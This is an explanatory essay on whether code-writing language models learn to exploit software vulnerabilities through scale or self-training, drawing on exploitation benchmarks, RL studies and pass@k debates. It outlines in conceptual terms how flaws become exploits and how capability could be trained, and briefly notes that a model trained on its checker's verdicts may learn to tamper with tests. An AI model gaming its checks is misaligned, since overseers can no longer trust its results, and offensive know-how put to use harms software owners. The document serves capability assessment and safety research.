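# How code-writing language models learn to exploit software vulnerabilities: model scale or self-training

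## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue a text one piece at a time. When enough of that text is source code, the model learns to write software. In 2021 the best code models could write short Python functions. By the spring of 2026 some could also attack software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 41 known flaws in Google's V8 JavaScript engine, and the model used 18 of them to run code of its choice.

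Language models may have become better at exploiting software vulnerabilities because they grew larger and were trained on more text. They may also have improved through self-training, in which developers let a model attempt tasks, check the results automatically and train it on the attempts that worked. Developers pursued both approaches over the same years, so either or both could explain the rising scores.

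### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something its owner did not permit. For example, a hypothetical program displays captions under photographs. Each file begins with the length of its caption. The program sets aside space for 100 characters, then copies in as many characters as the stated length, without checking that they fit. The missing check is the vulnerability, and it does no harm as long as every caption fits in that space.

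Now someone writes a file with a caption length of one million. The program copies past the end of its space into memory it isn't allowed to access, and the operating system stops it. That file is a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers a vulnerability, usually by crashing the program, without giving the attacker control. Maintainers find such files useful because they show that the flaw is real. But as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce the bug, not that an attacker could do damage with it.

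An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something for the attacker, such as running code of their choice. To exploit the caption program, an attacker would have to write a file whose surplus characters overwrite something important in memory with values that control the program rather than just crash it. The attacker does not choose what lies next to the caption in memory and often does not know where it is. Sometimes nothing useful is within reach, and the attacker can only crash the program.

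Lee and Brumley divide this distance into 16 separate capabilities on five levels. At the first level, an attacker gets the flawed lines to run, and at the second, triggers the bug. The third level is limited reading and writing of memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off region meant to contain the damage. The fourth is reading and writing memory anywhere in the process. At the fifth, the attacker decides what the processor executes. The caption file with its impossible length would reach the second level, which many earlier tests of language models counted as success.

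*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) offers several reasons why exploitation is so much harder than the earlier steps. Other security tasks, such as reproducing a known flaw, mostly call for reasoning about source code. Exploitation depends on what the compiled program does while it runs, such as where each piece of data sits in memory and what values the processor holds at a given instruction. The attacker has to try something, look at the result and revise the plan, over a long series of steps that each depend on the earlier ones. Modern systems also have defences against exploitation. Address space layout randomization moves code and data to new addresses at every start, so that the attacker cannot know them in advance. A stack canary is a secret value placed in memory so that the program can detect when it has been overwritten. Crashing a program does not require getting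 past either of these defences, but an exploit may have to get past several in a row.

A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities without being as good at exploiting them, as a trial by Anthropic on the Firefox browser illustrates. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox within two weeks in early 2026. Anthropic then asked the model to exploit the flaws it had reported. Several hundred test runs, which cost about $4,000, produced two working exploits, and both needed a test environment without the browser's sandbox. The trial covered only one model and one browser, and newer models do better.

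### How a code model is made

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives text and code split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from those before it. After every batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions slightly. Nobody marks which code is good, so the model learns from secure and insecure programs alike.

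Everything after that is post-training, which has two main forms. In training on worked examples, the model sees tasks with good solutions and learns to reproduce the solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. With code, the reward can come from a checker, an automatic test of whether the attempt succeeded. For an ordinary function, the checker might run the code on a few inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones.

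*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early case, OpenAI's Codex, in detail. Codex started from GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters that were already pretrained on text. The team continued next-token prediction on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, the code-hosting site. At the largest size, this took about as much computation as the original pretraining, so it makes more sense to count it as further pretraining than as post-training. The team then trained a variant, Codex-S, on worked examples from programming contests and open-source projects. They reported no reinforcement learning.

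The researchers wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests, to measure the effect. Given one attempt per problem, the 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none of them, Codex solved 28.8%, and Codex-S solved 37.7%. All three models are the same size, so parameter count cannot explain any of the difference.

### What counts as scale

Scale means the size of a model and of its pretraining, measured by the number of parameters, the number of pretraining tokens, and the number of computing operations used in pretraining. The number of operations is roughly proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade model size against the number of tokens. Some recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. These models have two parameter counts, total and active, and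 the active count may be far below the total.

Chen and colleagues found that Codex's error in predicting unseen code fell smoothly as the model grew. In their fit, the error is proportional to $N^{-0.13}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the layer that encodes tokens, so a model ten times larger has an error about 26% lower. The share of problems it solved rose from 13.2% at 300 million parameters to 28.8% at 12 billion, a little more than doubling with a fortyfold increase in size.

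That comparison works because the Codex models were trained on the same code. When training data differs, parameter count predicts performance poorly. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters but much less code in its training text, did roughly as well as the Codex model with 300 million. Anyone who attributes an ability to scale therefore needs to say which measure grew and what else changed with it.

### Self-training, and what only resembles it

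Self-training, also called bootstrapping, means training a model on its own attempts, kept or rewarded according to an automatic check. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use the term in a strict sense. Their model attempts capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string, and then trains on the attempts that a checker marks as successful. It gets no hints from people and no corrections to its failures. Reinforcement learning is also self-training when a checker gives the reward, but not when human raters do. In this strict sense, all the answers come from the model itself, so no teacher has shown it how to do anything it can newly do after training.

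Chen and colleagues used Codex to help choose the training problems for Codex-S, but this was not self-training. They had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and dropped the problems it never solved, then trained on the reference solutions instead of Codex's attempts.

Other methods also change a model's parameters but count as neither scale nor self-training. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a different, usually stronger, model. A small distilled model that writes exploits is weak evidence that small models can learn to do this on their own, because the model it learned from may have needed to be large to learn it. Training on human-written worked examples, such as an expert's solutions to security exercises, passes on the expert's knowledge.

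The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Improving the harness doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can determine whether an attack succeeds. Lee and Brumley ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a plain harness common to all the models they tested and again in OpenAI's own command-line tool. On one vulnerability, the model gained control over where execution went next in the plain harness, but it ran arbitrary code only in OpenAI's tool. One vulnerability is weak evidence of how much harnesses matter in general, but it is enough to show that a score reflects both the model and its harness.

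More computation at the time of use does not change the model either. The usual way to record it is pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ include a success; averaging over the tasks gives the score. Codex-S went from 37.7% with one attempt to 77.5% with 100, a larger gain than the one its extra training had brought.

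Wei and colleagues group five methods by when they use computation. Repeated attempts, longer attempts and automatic prompt rewriting use it at deployment, while the model is working on its target. Self-training and redesign of the agent's workflow use it beforehand, and of the five methods only self-training changes the model.

### The question before anyone could test it

Attempts to automate exploitation are older than language models. Wang and colleagues note that earlier systems often relied on strong assumptions, such as the flaw being of a certain type or particular defences being turned off. Language models became relevant in 2020 with GPT-3, which could write simple programs although OpenAI had not set out to train it for that.

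Chen and colleagues' July 2021 paper on Codex included an appendix on security. They tested how well the model could find vulnerabilities, and it did worse than even rudimentary static-analysis tools, which scan source code for known patterns of error. They found no case in which Codex gave a better or faster result. But they expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding context-dependent flaws that rule-based scanners tend to overlook, such as a missing permission check. They also judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware.

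Two other measurements in the same paper bear on exploitation, although the team designed neither to test it. They gave Codex descriptions that chained together simple text operations, and each added operation cut the share of correct programs by a factor of two to three. Even at a factor of two, ten more steps would cut success about a thousandfold. Exploits require long chains of steps, so a model with this weakness was unlikely to build one, even if it wrote single functions well. The team also asked Codex models of various sizes for code that sets up encryption, and the models often chose plainly insecure settings. Larger models wrote better code in general, but the team found no robust improvement in these settings over a tenfold range of model size. Chen and colleagues suspected that the cause was imitation of insecure code in the training data rather than a lack of ability.

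Nobody in that work asked Codex to turn a real vulnerability into an exploit. On the last day of 2021, Jennifer Fernick of the security firm NCC Group published *On the malicious use of large language models like GPT-3* (Fernick, 2021). She asked whether large language models could generate exploits and answered "we don't know". She called the article purely theoretical and offered no demonstration.

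Some of her reasons for thinking it possible are stronger than others. GPT-3 could already write working code in several languages. Its training text included Wikipedia, which describes classes of vulnerability in depth, often with sample code, and Codex had also learned from public repositories. These are good reasons to expect that a model would know something about exploitation. She also pointed to signs of abstract concepts inside neural networks and to systems that combine unlikely ideas, as in an armchair shaped like an avocado. Neither is much evidence that a model can keep track of memory in a running program.

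Her framing of the research has lasted better. She wanted researchers to ask the same question of existing general models and of models given additional training data or reinforcement aimed at finding or exploiting flaws. She also proposed a benchmark that would begin with syntactically correct code and end with exploits for known vulnerabilities in unpatched systems. Researchers could use it to compare a general model with a specially trained one, which is close to the comparison that the present question requires.

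### Four candidate answers

There are four answers worth testing.

1. Scale alone is enough. A sufficiently large model, once worked examples have taught it to follow instructions, can write exploits without ever having trained on its own attempts.
2. Self-training at fixed size is enough. Checked practice can take a model from failure to success while its parameters stay the same in number and its pretraining stays as it was.
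3. Each needs the other. A model that is too weak never succeeds, so there is nothing to train it on, and a large model without practice cannot put the whole chain together.
4. The ability comes with general coding skill, however the model acquired that skill. A model that programs well enough can also exploit, without any training aimed at exploitation.

General coding skill competes less directly with the other three explanations than they do with one another. Scale and self-training are things a developer does to a model, and either may produce the general skill that then lets the model write exploits. Suppose one developer enlarges pretraining, another has a model of fixed size practise everyday programming tasks with automatic tests, and both models end up equally good at programming and equally good at exploitation. Coding skill would then explain the exploits in both cases, even though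 the developers used different methods to produce it. The general-skill explanation does contradict the view that a model must practise exploitation to learn it.

Public information about Mythos Preview fits the idea of general skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at security tasks. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that the model's developers did not explicitly train these capabilities. Even if this is accurate, it does not settle whether they came from scale or self-training, because a general-purpose model may have had a great deal of checked practice at ordinary programming.

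## What the workings of training predict

Some limits on what a model can learn are predictable from its training method, before any security test. A model that trains on its own successes needs some initial successes to learn from, and one that imitates text has trouble with anything people seldom write down. Both limits apply to exploitation, so in theory neither self-training nor scale is the obvious explanation.

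### The self-training loop

In self-training, the model makes several attempts at each task, trains on the results of checking those attempts, and repeats the process. After each round, it can do some tasks it used to fail, so the developer can add harder ones.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early version of self-training for language models. They showed GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked solutions and had it write out its reasoning on thousands of questions. They kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the resulting model. On sums of numbers with one to five digits, GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and hardly any longer ones. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% right overall, while a version trained on 10,000 sums without any reasoning got 76.3%. On a set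 of commonsense questions, it came within half a percentage point of a model 30 times larger that had trained on the answers alone.

In the plain loop, the model stops improving when it stops solving new problems, because it has nothing new to train on. STaR addresses this by showing the model the correct answer to each question it missed and asking for reasoning that leads to that answer. Because it uses these hints, STaR is only partly self-training in the strict sense.

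*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) had models write the tasks as well. Each task was a programming puzzle, a short Python function that returns "true" only for a correct answer, so running the function checks the answer. Three GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters read some example puzzles, wrote new ones, tried to solve each up to 128 times and trained on the solutions that worked. Training on its own puzzles and solutions raised the share of test puzzles that the largest model solved within 100 attempts from 7.5% to 20.6%.

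The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much the checker matters. The team also trained the 2.7-billion-parameter model on a million puzzles and solutions from OpenAI's larger Codex, which is distillation. It reached 21.5% with unchecked solutions and 38.2% with only those that ran correctly. The same student also did better with puzzles from a larger model, reaching 15.4% with those from the 125-million-parameter model and 18.9% with those from the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The larger models wrote more varied puzzles, which may be why the student learned more from them. The gains from the loop levelled off quickly, and the team stopped after the second round because it added so little.

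By 2025 researchers were using RL to update the model and rewarding it for setting itself tasks of the right difficulty. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model both proposes and solves small coding problems, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that gives a stated output. A Python interpreter checks the answers. The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise its reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so hard but solvable tasks bring the highest reward. This training uses no outside problems or solutions, although the base model had already been trained on a great deal of human code.

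Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a model practising only against an interpreter can learn every intricacy of Python without learning what real codebases contain. They instead trained a 32-billion-parameter code model, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, in real software repositories. The model introduced a bug, wrote tests that exposed it, and then tried to repair the program. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a version of the same model that practised on issues and tests prepared by people.

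In their variations on the method, practice at repairing a fixed stock of bugs from earlier runs worked less well than practice on bugs that changed along with the model. But rewarding the bug-writing role for hitting the right difficulty made almost no difference compared with rewarding it for any valid bug. This is some evidence that the gains don't come from the reward scheme in *Absolute Zero*, although the scheme sounds sensible.

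All of these systems were trained on ordinary programming or reasoning tasks. Their results show that a model of fixed size can improve by training on its own checked attempts, but they don't establish whether exploiting vulnerabilities is the same kind of task.

### Why exploitation suits a machine check

Success is easier to check in exploitation than in most programming, which makes exploitation better suited to this loop in that respect. An exploit succeeds or fails depending on whether it gives the attacker something the software was supposed to withhold, whereas how well a program is designed is a matter of judgement, and a test suite covers only part of what its users want.

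The security researcher Heelan reports in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that he gave agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and they produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. He thinks a task can be automated on this scale if an agent can search for solutions without human help and a fast, accurate check can confirm them. He calls exploit development the ideal case because the environment is easy to build, the tools are well understood, and the check only has to establish whether the program has done something that it cannot do in normal operation.

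Heelan was writing about using already trained models to search for exploits. The argument also applies to training because both require an environment where the model can fail thousands of times and a way to judge the results without an expert.

Other parts of a cyberattack fit less well. Breaking into a live network, moving through it and staying there all involve searching in the real environment, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation, so a model can't try a thousand variants and keep the best. Heelan thinks his experiments are less informative about these tasks, and any prediction about training for them needs the same caution.

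A checker can also reward the wrong thing, because a model that trains on its successes will learn whatever passes, including ways to get around the check. Wei, Sun and colleagues restored the original test files before marking each repair, in case the model had altered them, and deleted the repository's history, where it might have found the answer.

### When practice teaches nothing

Many of the RL studies discussed here use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same task. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out why it can stall. Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The training procedure gives it the weight

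$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Attempts with positive weight become more likely and attempts with negative weight less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, all the weights are zero, and the task has no effect on the model. The same happens if every attempt succeeds.

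A group therefore teaches something only when it contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of that is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With 16 attempts per group and a 5% success rate, about 56% of groups are useful. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 1.6% are. At one in a million, the developer would have to run about 62,500 groups to get one that is useful. Larger groups don't help much when $p$ is small, because the chance that a group is useful is then close to $G \times p$. Doubling the group size doubles both that chance and the number of attempts, so the developer still needs about $1/p$ attempts for each success. Methods such as STaR, which keep only the successes, have the same problem when successes are rare.

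Exploitation attempts are also long. Heelan allowed each run up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. At that price and a success rate of one in a thousand, each success would cost about $30,000. A developer running its own model would pay less than the public price, but its cost per success would still depend on the success rate.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. A coding model made four attempts at each of a set of automatically generated bugs in real repositories. Of the 63 groups of four attempts, 47 contained only failures and three only successes, so the model learned nothing from 79% of them. The tasks also seem to have varied a great deal in difficulty. If the model had had the same chance of success on every task, a success rate of about 5.6% would have produced the observed share of mixed groups, but even one group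 with four successes would then have been extremely unlikely, and there were three. Most tasks were probably too hard for the model and a few were easy, and the useful practice came from the narrow range of difficulty in between.

Scale may determine whether a model can begin to improve through self-training. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model than GPT-J, could not do so even on arithmetic. If larger models occasionally succeed at exploitation and smaller ones never do, self-training will work only for the larger ones, even with the same training method. This is the third of the four candidate answers, in which scale and self-training each need the other.

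A model that has mastered each part of a task separately may still fail to learn the whole task through RL. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested three small language models on synthetic tasks that chained simple operations together. Some of the models could carry out every operation reliably but did not improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of training on worked combinations, they produced a few complete solutions, and RL then led to substantial gains. Similarly, a model might understand memory layouts, debuggers and JavaScript engines individually but never produce a complete exploit for RL to reinforce.

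Developers can lower the threshold without enlarging the model. They can start with easier tasks and move to harder ones, or give partial credit for intermediate results, so that attempts can earn different rewards even when all of them fail. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a four-billion-parameter model solved none of 100 test puzzles from a synthetic family, with 128 attempts at each. After RL in several stages, it solved all of them.

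A stronger model can also supply successful solutions when a model finds none itself. Liang and colleagues gave the 47 tasks on which their model had always failed to a stronger "teacher", which solved 17 of them at least once. After brief training on the teacher's solutions, the smaller model began to succeed occasionally on three of five such tasks that the team retested. With the teacher's help, it eventually reached 31.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 27.7%, while self-play without the teacher reached 29.1%. This is partly distillation, so it is weaker evidence of what a model could find on its own.

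### Does reinforcement learning add ability or only reliability?

The stall is closely related to a dispute that has run since the spring of 2025 over whether RL can teach a model anything new. If RL can only reinforce solutions the model already produces occasionally, then it makes the model more reliable, but the model could have exploited the same vulnerabilities before RL, given enough attempts.

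Researchers usually test this with pass@k. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k at large $k$ as a measure of coverage, or what the model can solve at all. If RL raises reliability but leaves coverage unchanged, it has sharpened the model.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems a model solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share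 it solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The problems that the RL-trained models could solve were nearly a subset of those that the base models could solve.

Distillation had a different effect in the same study. A model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, which the team took to mean that it had learned something new.

Later work supported part of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Without RL, the model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used a better method of sampling answers from the base model, without changing its parameters. Sampling this way took more computation but nearly matched RL on the kinds of problem that RL had trained for.

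One reply was that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, since a model allowed hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a stricter score that also requires the reasoning to be correct, and concluded that RL promotes correct reasoning. The objection is fair for mathematics, although Yue and colleagues had inspected some of the hardest solved problems by hand and found at least one sound argument from the base model for 24 out of 25. It is weaker for programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the pattern there was the same.

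A more serious challenge came from tasks that the base model failed on every attempt. ProRL, a method of prolonged RL training, extended what a model could solve on a set of letter puzzles that its base model had handled badly. *RL Grokking Recipe* gives a clearer example, in which a model went from no successes in 128 attempts at synthetic puzzles to complete success. Roughly 12,800 failures don't rule out the base model succeeding once in ten thousand attempts, but a solution that rare is of little use, and it seems reasonable to call producing it reliably a new ability.

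*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) best explains why the two camps disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. RL on such problems raised pass@1 and left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues would predict. When RL instead used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, where it had been close to zero. RL added ability only at the edge of what the model could already do. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming benchmarks heavily, so they fall well within what models can already do.

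*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about which training method narrows a model's coverage, and even about whether coverage narrows. The order of training may partly explain the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after training on worked examples only sharpened the model. Cai and colleagues tried ordinary RL on five models and found that pass@256 fell by half a point on average. When they first showed each model a few of a teacher's solutions to problems near its limit, pass@256 ended up 9.8 points above that of the base models. Whether RL adds ability seems to depend mainly on what the model can do beforehand.

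Exploitation probably fits the conditions that favour RL better than school mathematics does. Few models have practised it heavily, so they have room to improve, and its problems naturally range from easy to hard. It also involves many rounds of acting and observing. Yue and colleagues tested models on problems answered in a single response, and they suggested that RL might have taught the models nothing new partly because they did not interact with an environment. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a model that works with a debugger for an hour.

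### What scale contributes

The argument for scale begins with the pretraining data. Public repositories hold a vast amount of code, and people have written bug reports, security advisories and patches for it. Patches are especially instructive because they put the flawed lines next to the corrected ones, often with a sentence about what went wrong. A model that learns to predict the correction has to learn something about the flaw. Larger models predict text better, as the Codex measurements showed.

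The argument is plausible, but better prediction does not guarantee better security knowledge. The larger Codex models were no more reliable than the smaller ones at choosing secure encryption settings.

The evidence is firmer that pretraining decides how much a model can gain from practice. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, models that solved more problems within $k$ attempts before RL generally also solved more afterwards. Zhao and colleagues ran their self-play method on coding models of three sizes, and the larger ones gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. They tested only three models, and none attempted exploits. Still, the smaller models fell further behind with practice, which suggests that size gives a model more than a head start.

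Scale may also make a model more reliable at each step, which matters a great deal in a long task. Suppose an exploit needs 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model gets each one right with the same probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of a complete exploit is then $q^{20}$, which is 12% when $q$ is 0.90 and 67% when $q$ is 0.98. The table combines this with the earlier formula for groups of 16 attempts.

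| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Groups of 16 that teach something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 0.0015% |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 87% |
| 0.98 | 67% | 99.8% |

Codex in 2021, which lost at least half its successes with each added operation, would have been in the top row at best. It could have practised 20-step exploits almost indefinitely without a complete success to learn from. A modest gain in per-step reliability, from 0.70 to 0.90, turns a task that teaches a model almost nothing into a productive one. Partial credit helps most in the upper rows. At 0.70 per step, a model gets through the first five steps in 17% of attempts, so a checker that gave credit for those steps would make about 95% of groups useful.

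The table also shows how the claim that RL only sharpens existing abilities and the claim that it creates new ones can both be true of the same model, depending on whether one looks at single steps or the whole task. Suppose RL only makes each step more reliable, raising the success rate per step from 0.70 to 0.98. The model could already get any single step right, so RL has only sharpened that ability. But its success rate on the whole task rises from less than one in a thousand to two in three, and a test with a few dozen attempts would show what looks like a new ability.

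Real exploits don't follow this model exactly. Some steps are much harder than others, and a single impossible step reduces the chance of success to zero, however reliable the rest are. But a language model that detects a failed step can try again. If it always detects failures and gets one retry per step, a reliability of 0.90 per step becomes 0.99, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%. Exploit development provides frequent feedback, since a crash or a wrong value in memory shows that a step has failed. Recovering from mistakes could therefore raise the chance of success as much as making fewer of them, and either improvement could come from scale or from practice.

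### Are sudden jumps real?

Researchers have long disagreed over whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly as they grow. Sceptics argue that many such jumps are artefacts of the metric. A score that counts only complete success stays near zero while the underlying skill improves and then rises sharply, even though the reliability of single steps would improve gradually in the same models. In the example above, raising per-step reliability from 0.90 to 0.98, an increase of about 9%, multiplies the rate of complete exploits by more than five.

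The sceptics are right about the arithmetic, so evaluators who score intermediate steps may see an ability coming before the first complete exploit. The jump still matters, because an attacker gains nothing from 19 correct steps out of 20. Complete success is therefore the right measure of what a model can be used for.

Self-training could also cause a jump that no choice of metric would remove. While a model almost never succeeds, practice has almost no effect. Once it succeeds occasionally, training makes successes more frequent, so more groups of attempts provide a useful training signal and learning speeds up. A developer who applied the same RL procedure to a series of gradually larger models might see no effect on several of them and a large one on the next, with a jump in the model's skill at each single step.

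A jump in scores between two generations of models, like the one Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, is therefore compatible with all four answers. Telling them apart requires success rates on single steps before and after RL, which developers seldom publish.

### What nobody wrote down

The case for scale depends on pretraining data containing enough to learn from. The data do for ordinary programming, but the public record of exploit writing is much thinner. People publish finished exploits and some write-ups, but they rarely record the failed attempts and long debugging that led to them, and professionals often have good reason to publish nothing. When GPT-5.2 solved the hardest of Heelan's scenarios, he couldn't find a written example of its approach. He suspected that experienced exploit developers already knew it but had never written it down.

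His vulnerability was also new, so no exploit for it could have been in the training data. The agents worked by reading source code, debugging, and trial and error. They did rely on publicly described gaps in the defences, so part of what they needed was available in text. The rest looks more like general skill in programming and debugging than recall. That counts against the idea that a large model simply absorbs exploit writing from text, and it fits either practice with checked results or the transfer of general coding skill. Studies that train models of fixed size on security tasks directly test the effect of such practice.

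If the relevant text is scarce, model developers might be able to remove it. One proposal is to leave material on offensive security out of the pretraining data of code-writing models. Its defenders argue that a programmer needs to know about common mistakes and how to avoid them, but not how to turn them into attacks. Compilers and operating systems apply defences such as address space layout randomization automatically, so a programmer can write safe software without knowing how attackers get past them. Details of particular recent vulnerabilities are of little use to someone writing new code, but they help attackers target unpatched systems.

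A model ignorant of attacks may write less secure programs, though it is hard to say how strong this objection is. If Codex's poor encryption settings did come from imitating insecure code, bad examples can also do harm. A more practical difficulty is deciding what to exclude from training, since a bug report written for maintainers may contain most of what an attacker wants to know.

One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments gives some support to the proposal to leave the text out of pretraining, because it shows that a gap in pretraining can prevent later practice from working. They varied how much of the pretraining data came from an unfamiliar setting, which had the same underlying arithmetic but a different story around it, and then ran RL on problems from both settings. When the pretraining data included none of the unfamiliar setting, or only 0.1%, RL failed to carry the skill over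 to it. With 1%, RL succeeded even on the hardest problems.

The percentages probably don't transfer from toy arithmetic to security. One per cent of a corpus of ten trillion tokens is 100 billion tokens, probably more than has ever been written about exploitation, yet current models can write exploits. They likely learn most of what they need from related material on operating systems, compilers, memory management and debugging. No developer could remove all of that from a model meant to write software.

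Self-training further weakens the proposal to remove exploit write-ups from the training data. If a model has enough general skill to succeed at an exploit once in a few hundred attempts, practice with checked results will produce the examples that the developer left out, and they will match the model's own way of working better than any published write-up. Removing the text might still lower the initial success rate enough to keep self-training from starting, particularly in smaller models. It would be a weaker safeguard against a developer, or anyone else with the model's parameters and a training budget, who deliberately had the model practise exploits.

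## How exploitation is tested, and what a score can hide

Most of the evidence on scale and self-training consists of scores on a few public tests. A model may score higher because it is better at exploitation, or because it has seen the solutions, had more time, or passed a faulty check. Some of these other effects grow with model size or self-training, so an experimenter can easily mistake them for skill.

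### What the tests require

| Test | What the model receives | What it must produce | How success is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench, Cybench | A puzzle and its files | A hidden string | Comparison with the correct string |
| CyberGym | Unpatched source code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the program | A crash before the patch and none after it |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description and a crashing input | Unauthorised code execution | A secret string, then a second model's judgement |
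| ExploitBench | Source code, a description and the patch | As many of 16 capabilities as possible | A separate automatic check for each |

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes the two CTF suites. NYU CTF Bench has about 200 problems from competitions between 2017 and 2023, and Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. CTF problems cover codebreaking, digital forensics and websites as well as attacks on programs, so a model can raise its total without getting better at exploitation. The programs also tend to be small, with flaws the organisers planted for contestants to find.

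*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,507 real flaws in 188 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds random inputs to open-source software. The programs are compiled with sanitizers, added checks that stop a program when it makes a memory error. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced more of the flaws when it had more information: 3.5% with source code alone, 9.4% with a description, 13.1% with a record of where the original crash happened, and 17.1% with the patch as well.

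ExploitGym, built by a team that overlaps with CyberGym's, gives the model a crashing input, which is what the model must produce in CyberGym. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues turned the standard defences off for their main runs, then repeated the successful attacks with the defences on. ExploitBench covers only 41 flaws, all in V8, but Lee and Brumley kept V8's defences on throughout.

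### Why crashes and control need separate counts

In ExploitBench's common harness, Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 flaws, and the best publicly available model triggered 27. The gap was wider for running code of the model's choice, which Mythos Preview did on 18 flaws and the public models on none. A combined score would make this second gap look smaller. It could also mislead in a training experiment, because a model that practised only reproducing crashes could raise its score without getting any closer to controlling a program.

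Counting crashes also misses some flaws that an attacker can use. Lee and Brumley found that flaws in the part of V8 that compiles JavaScript to machine code rarely cause crashes, because they usually produce wrong machine code rather than an immediate memory error. In one ExploitGym task, the supplied input crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal version. GPT-5.4 still developed that input into an exploit that achieved code execution, with the defences off.

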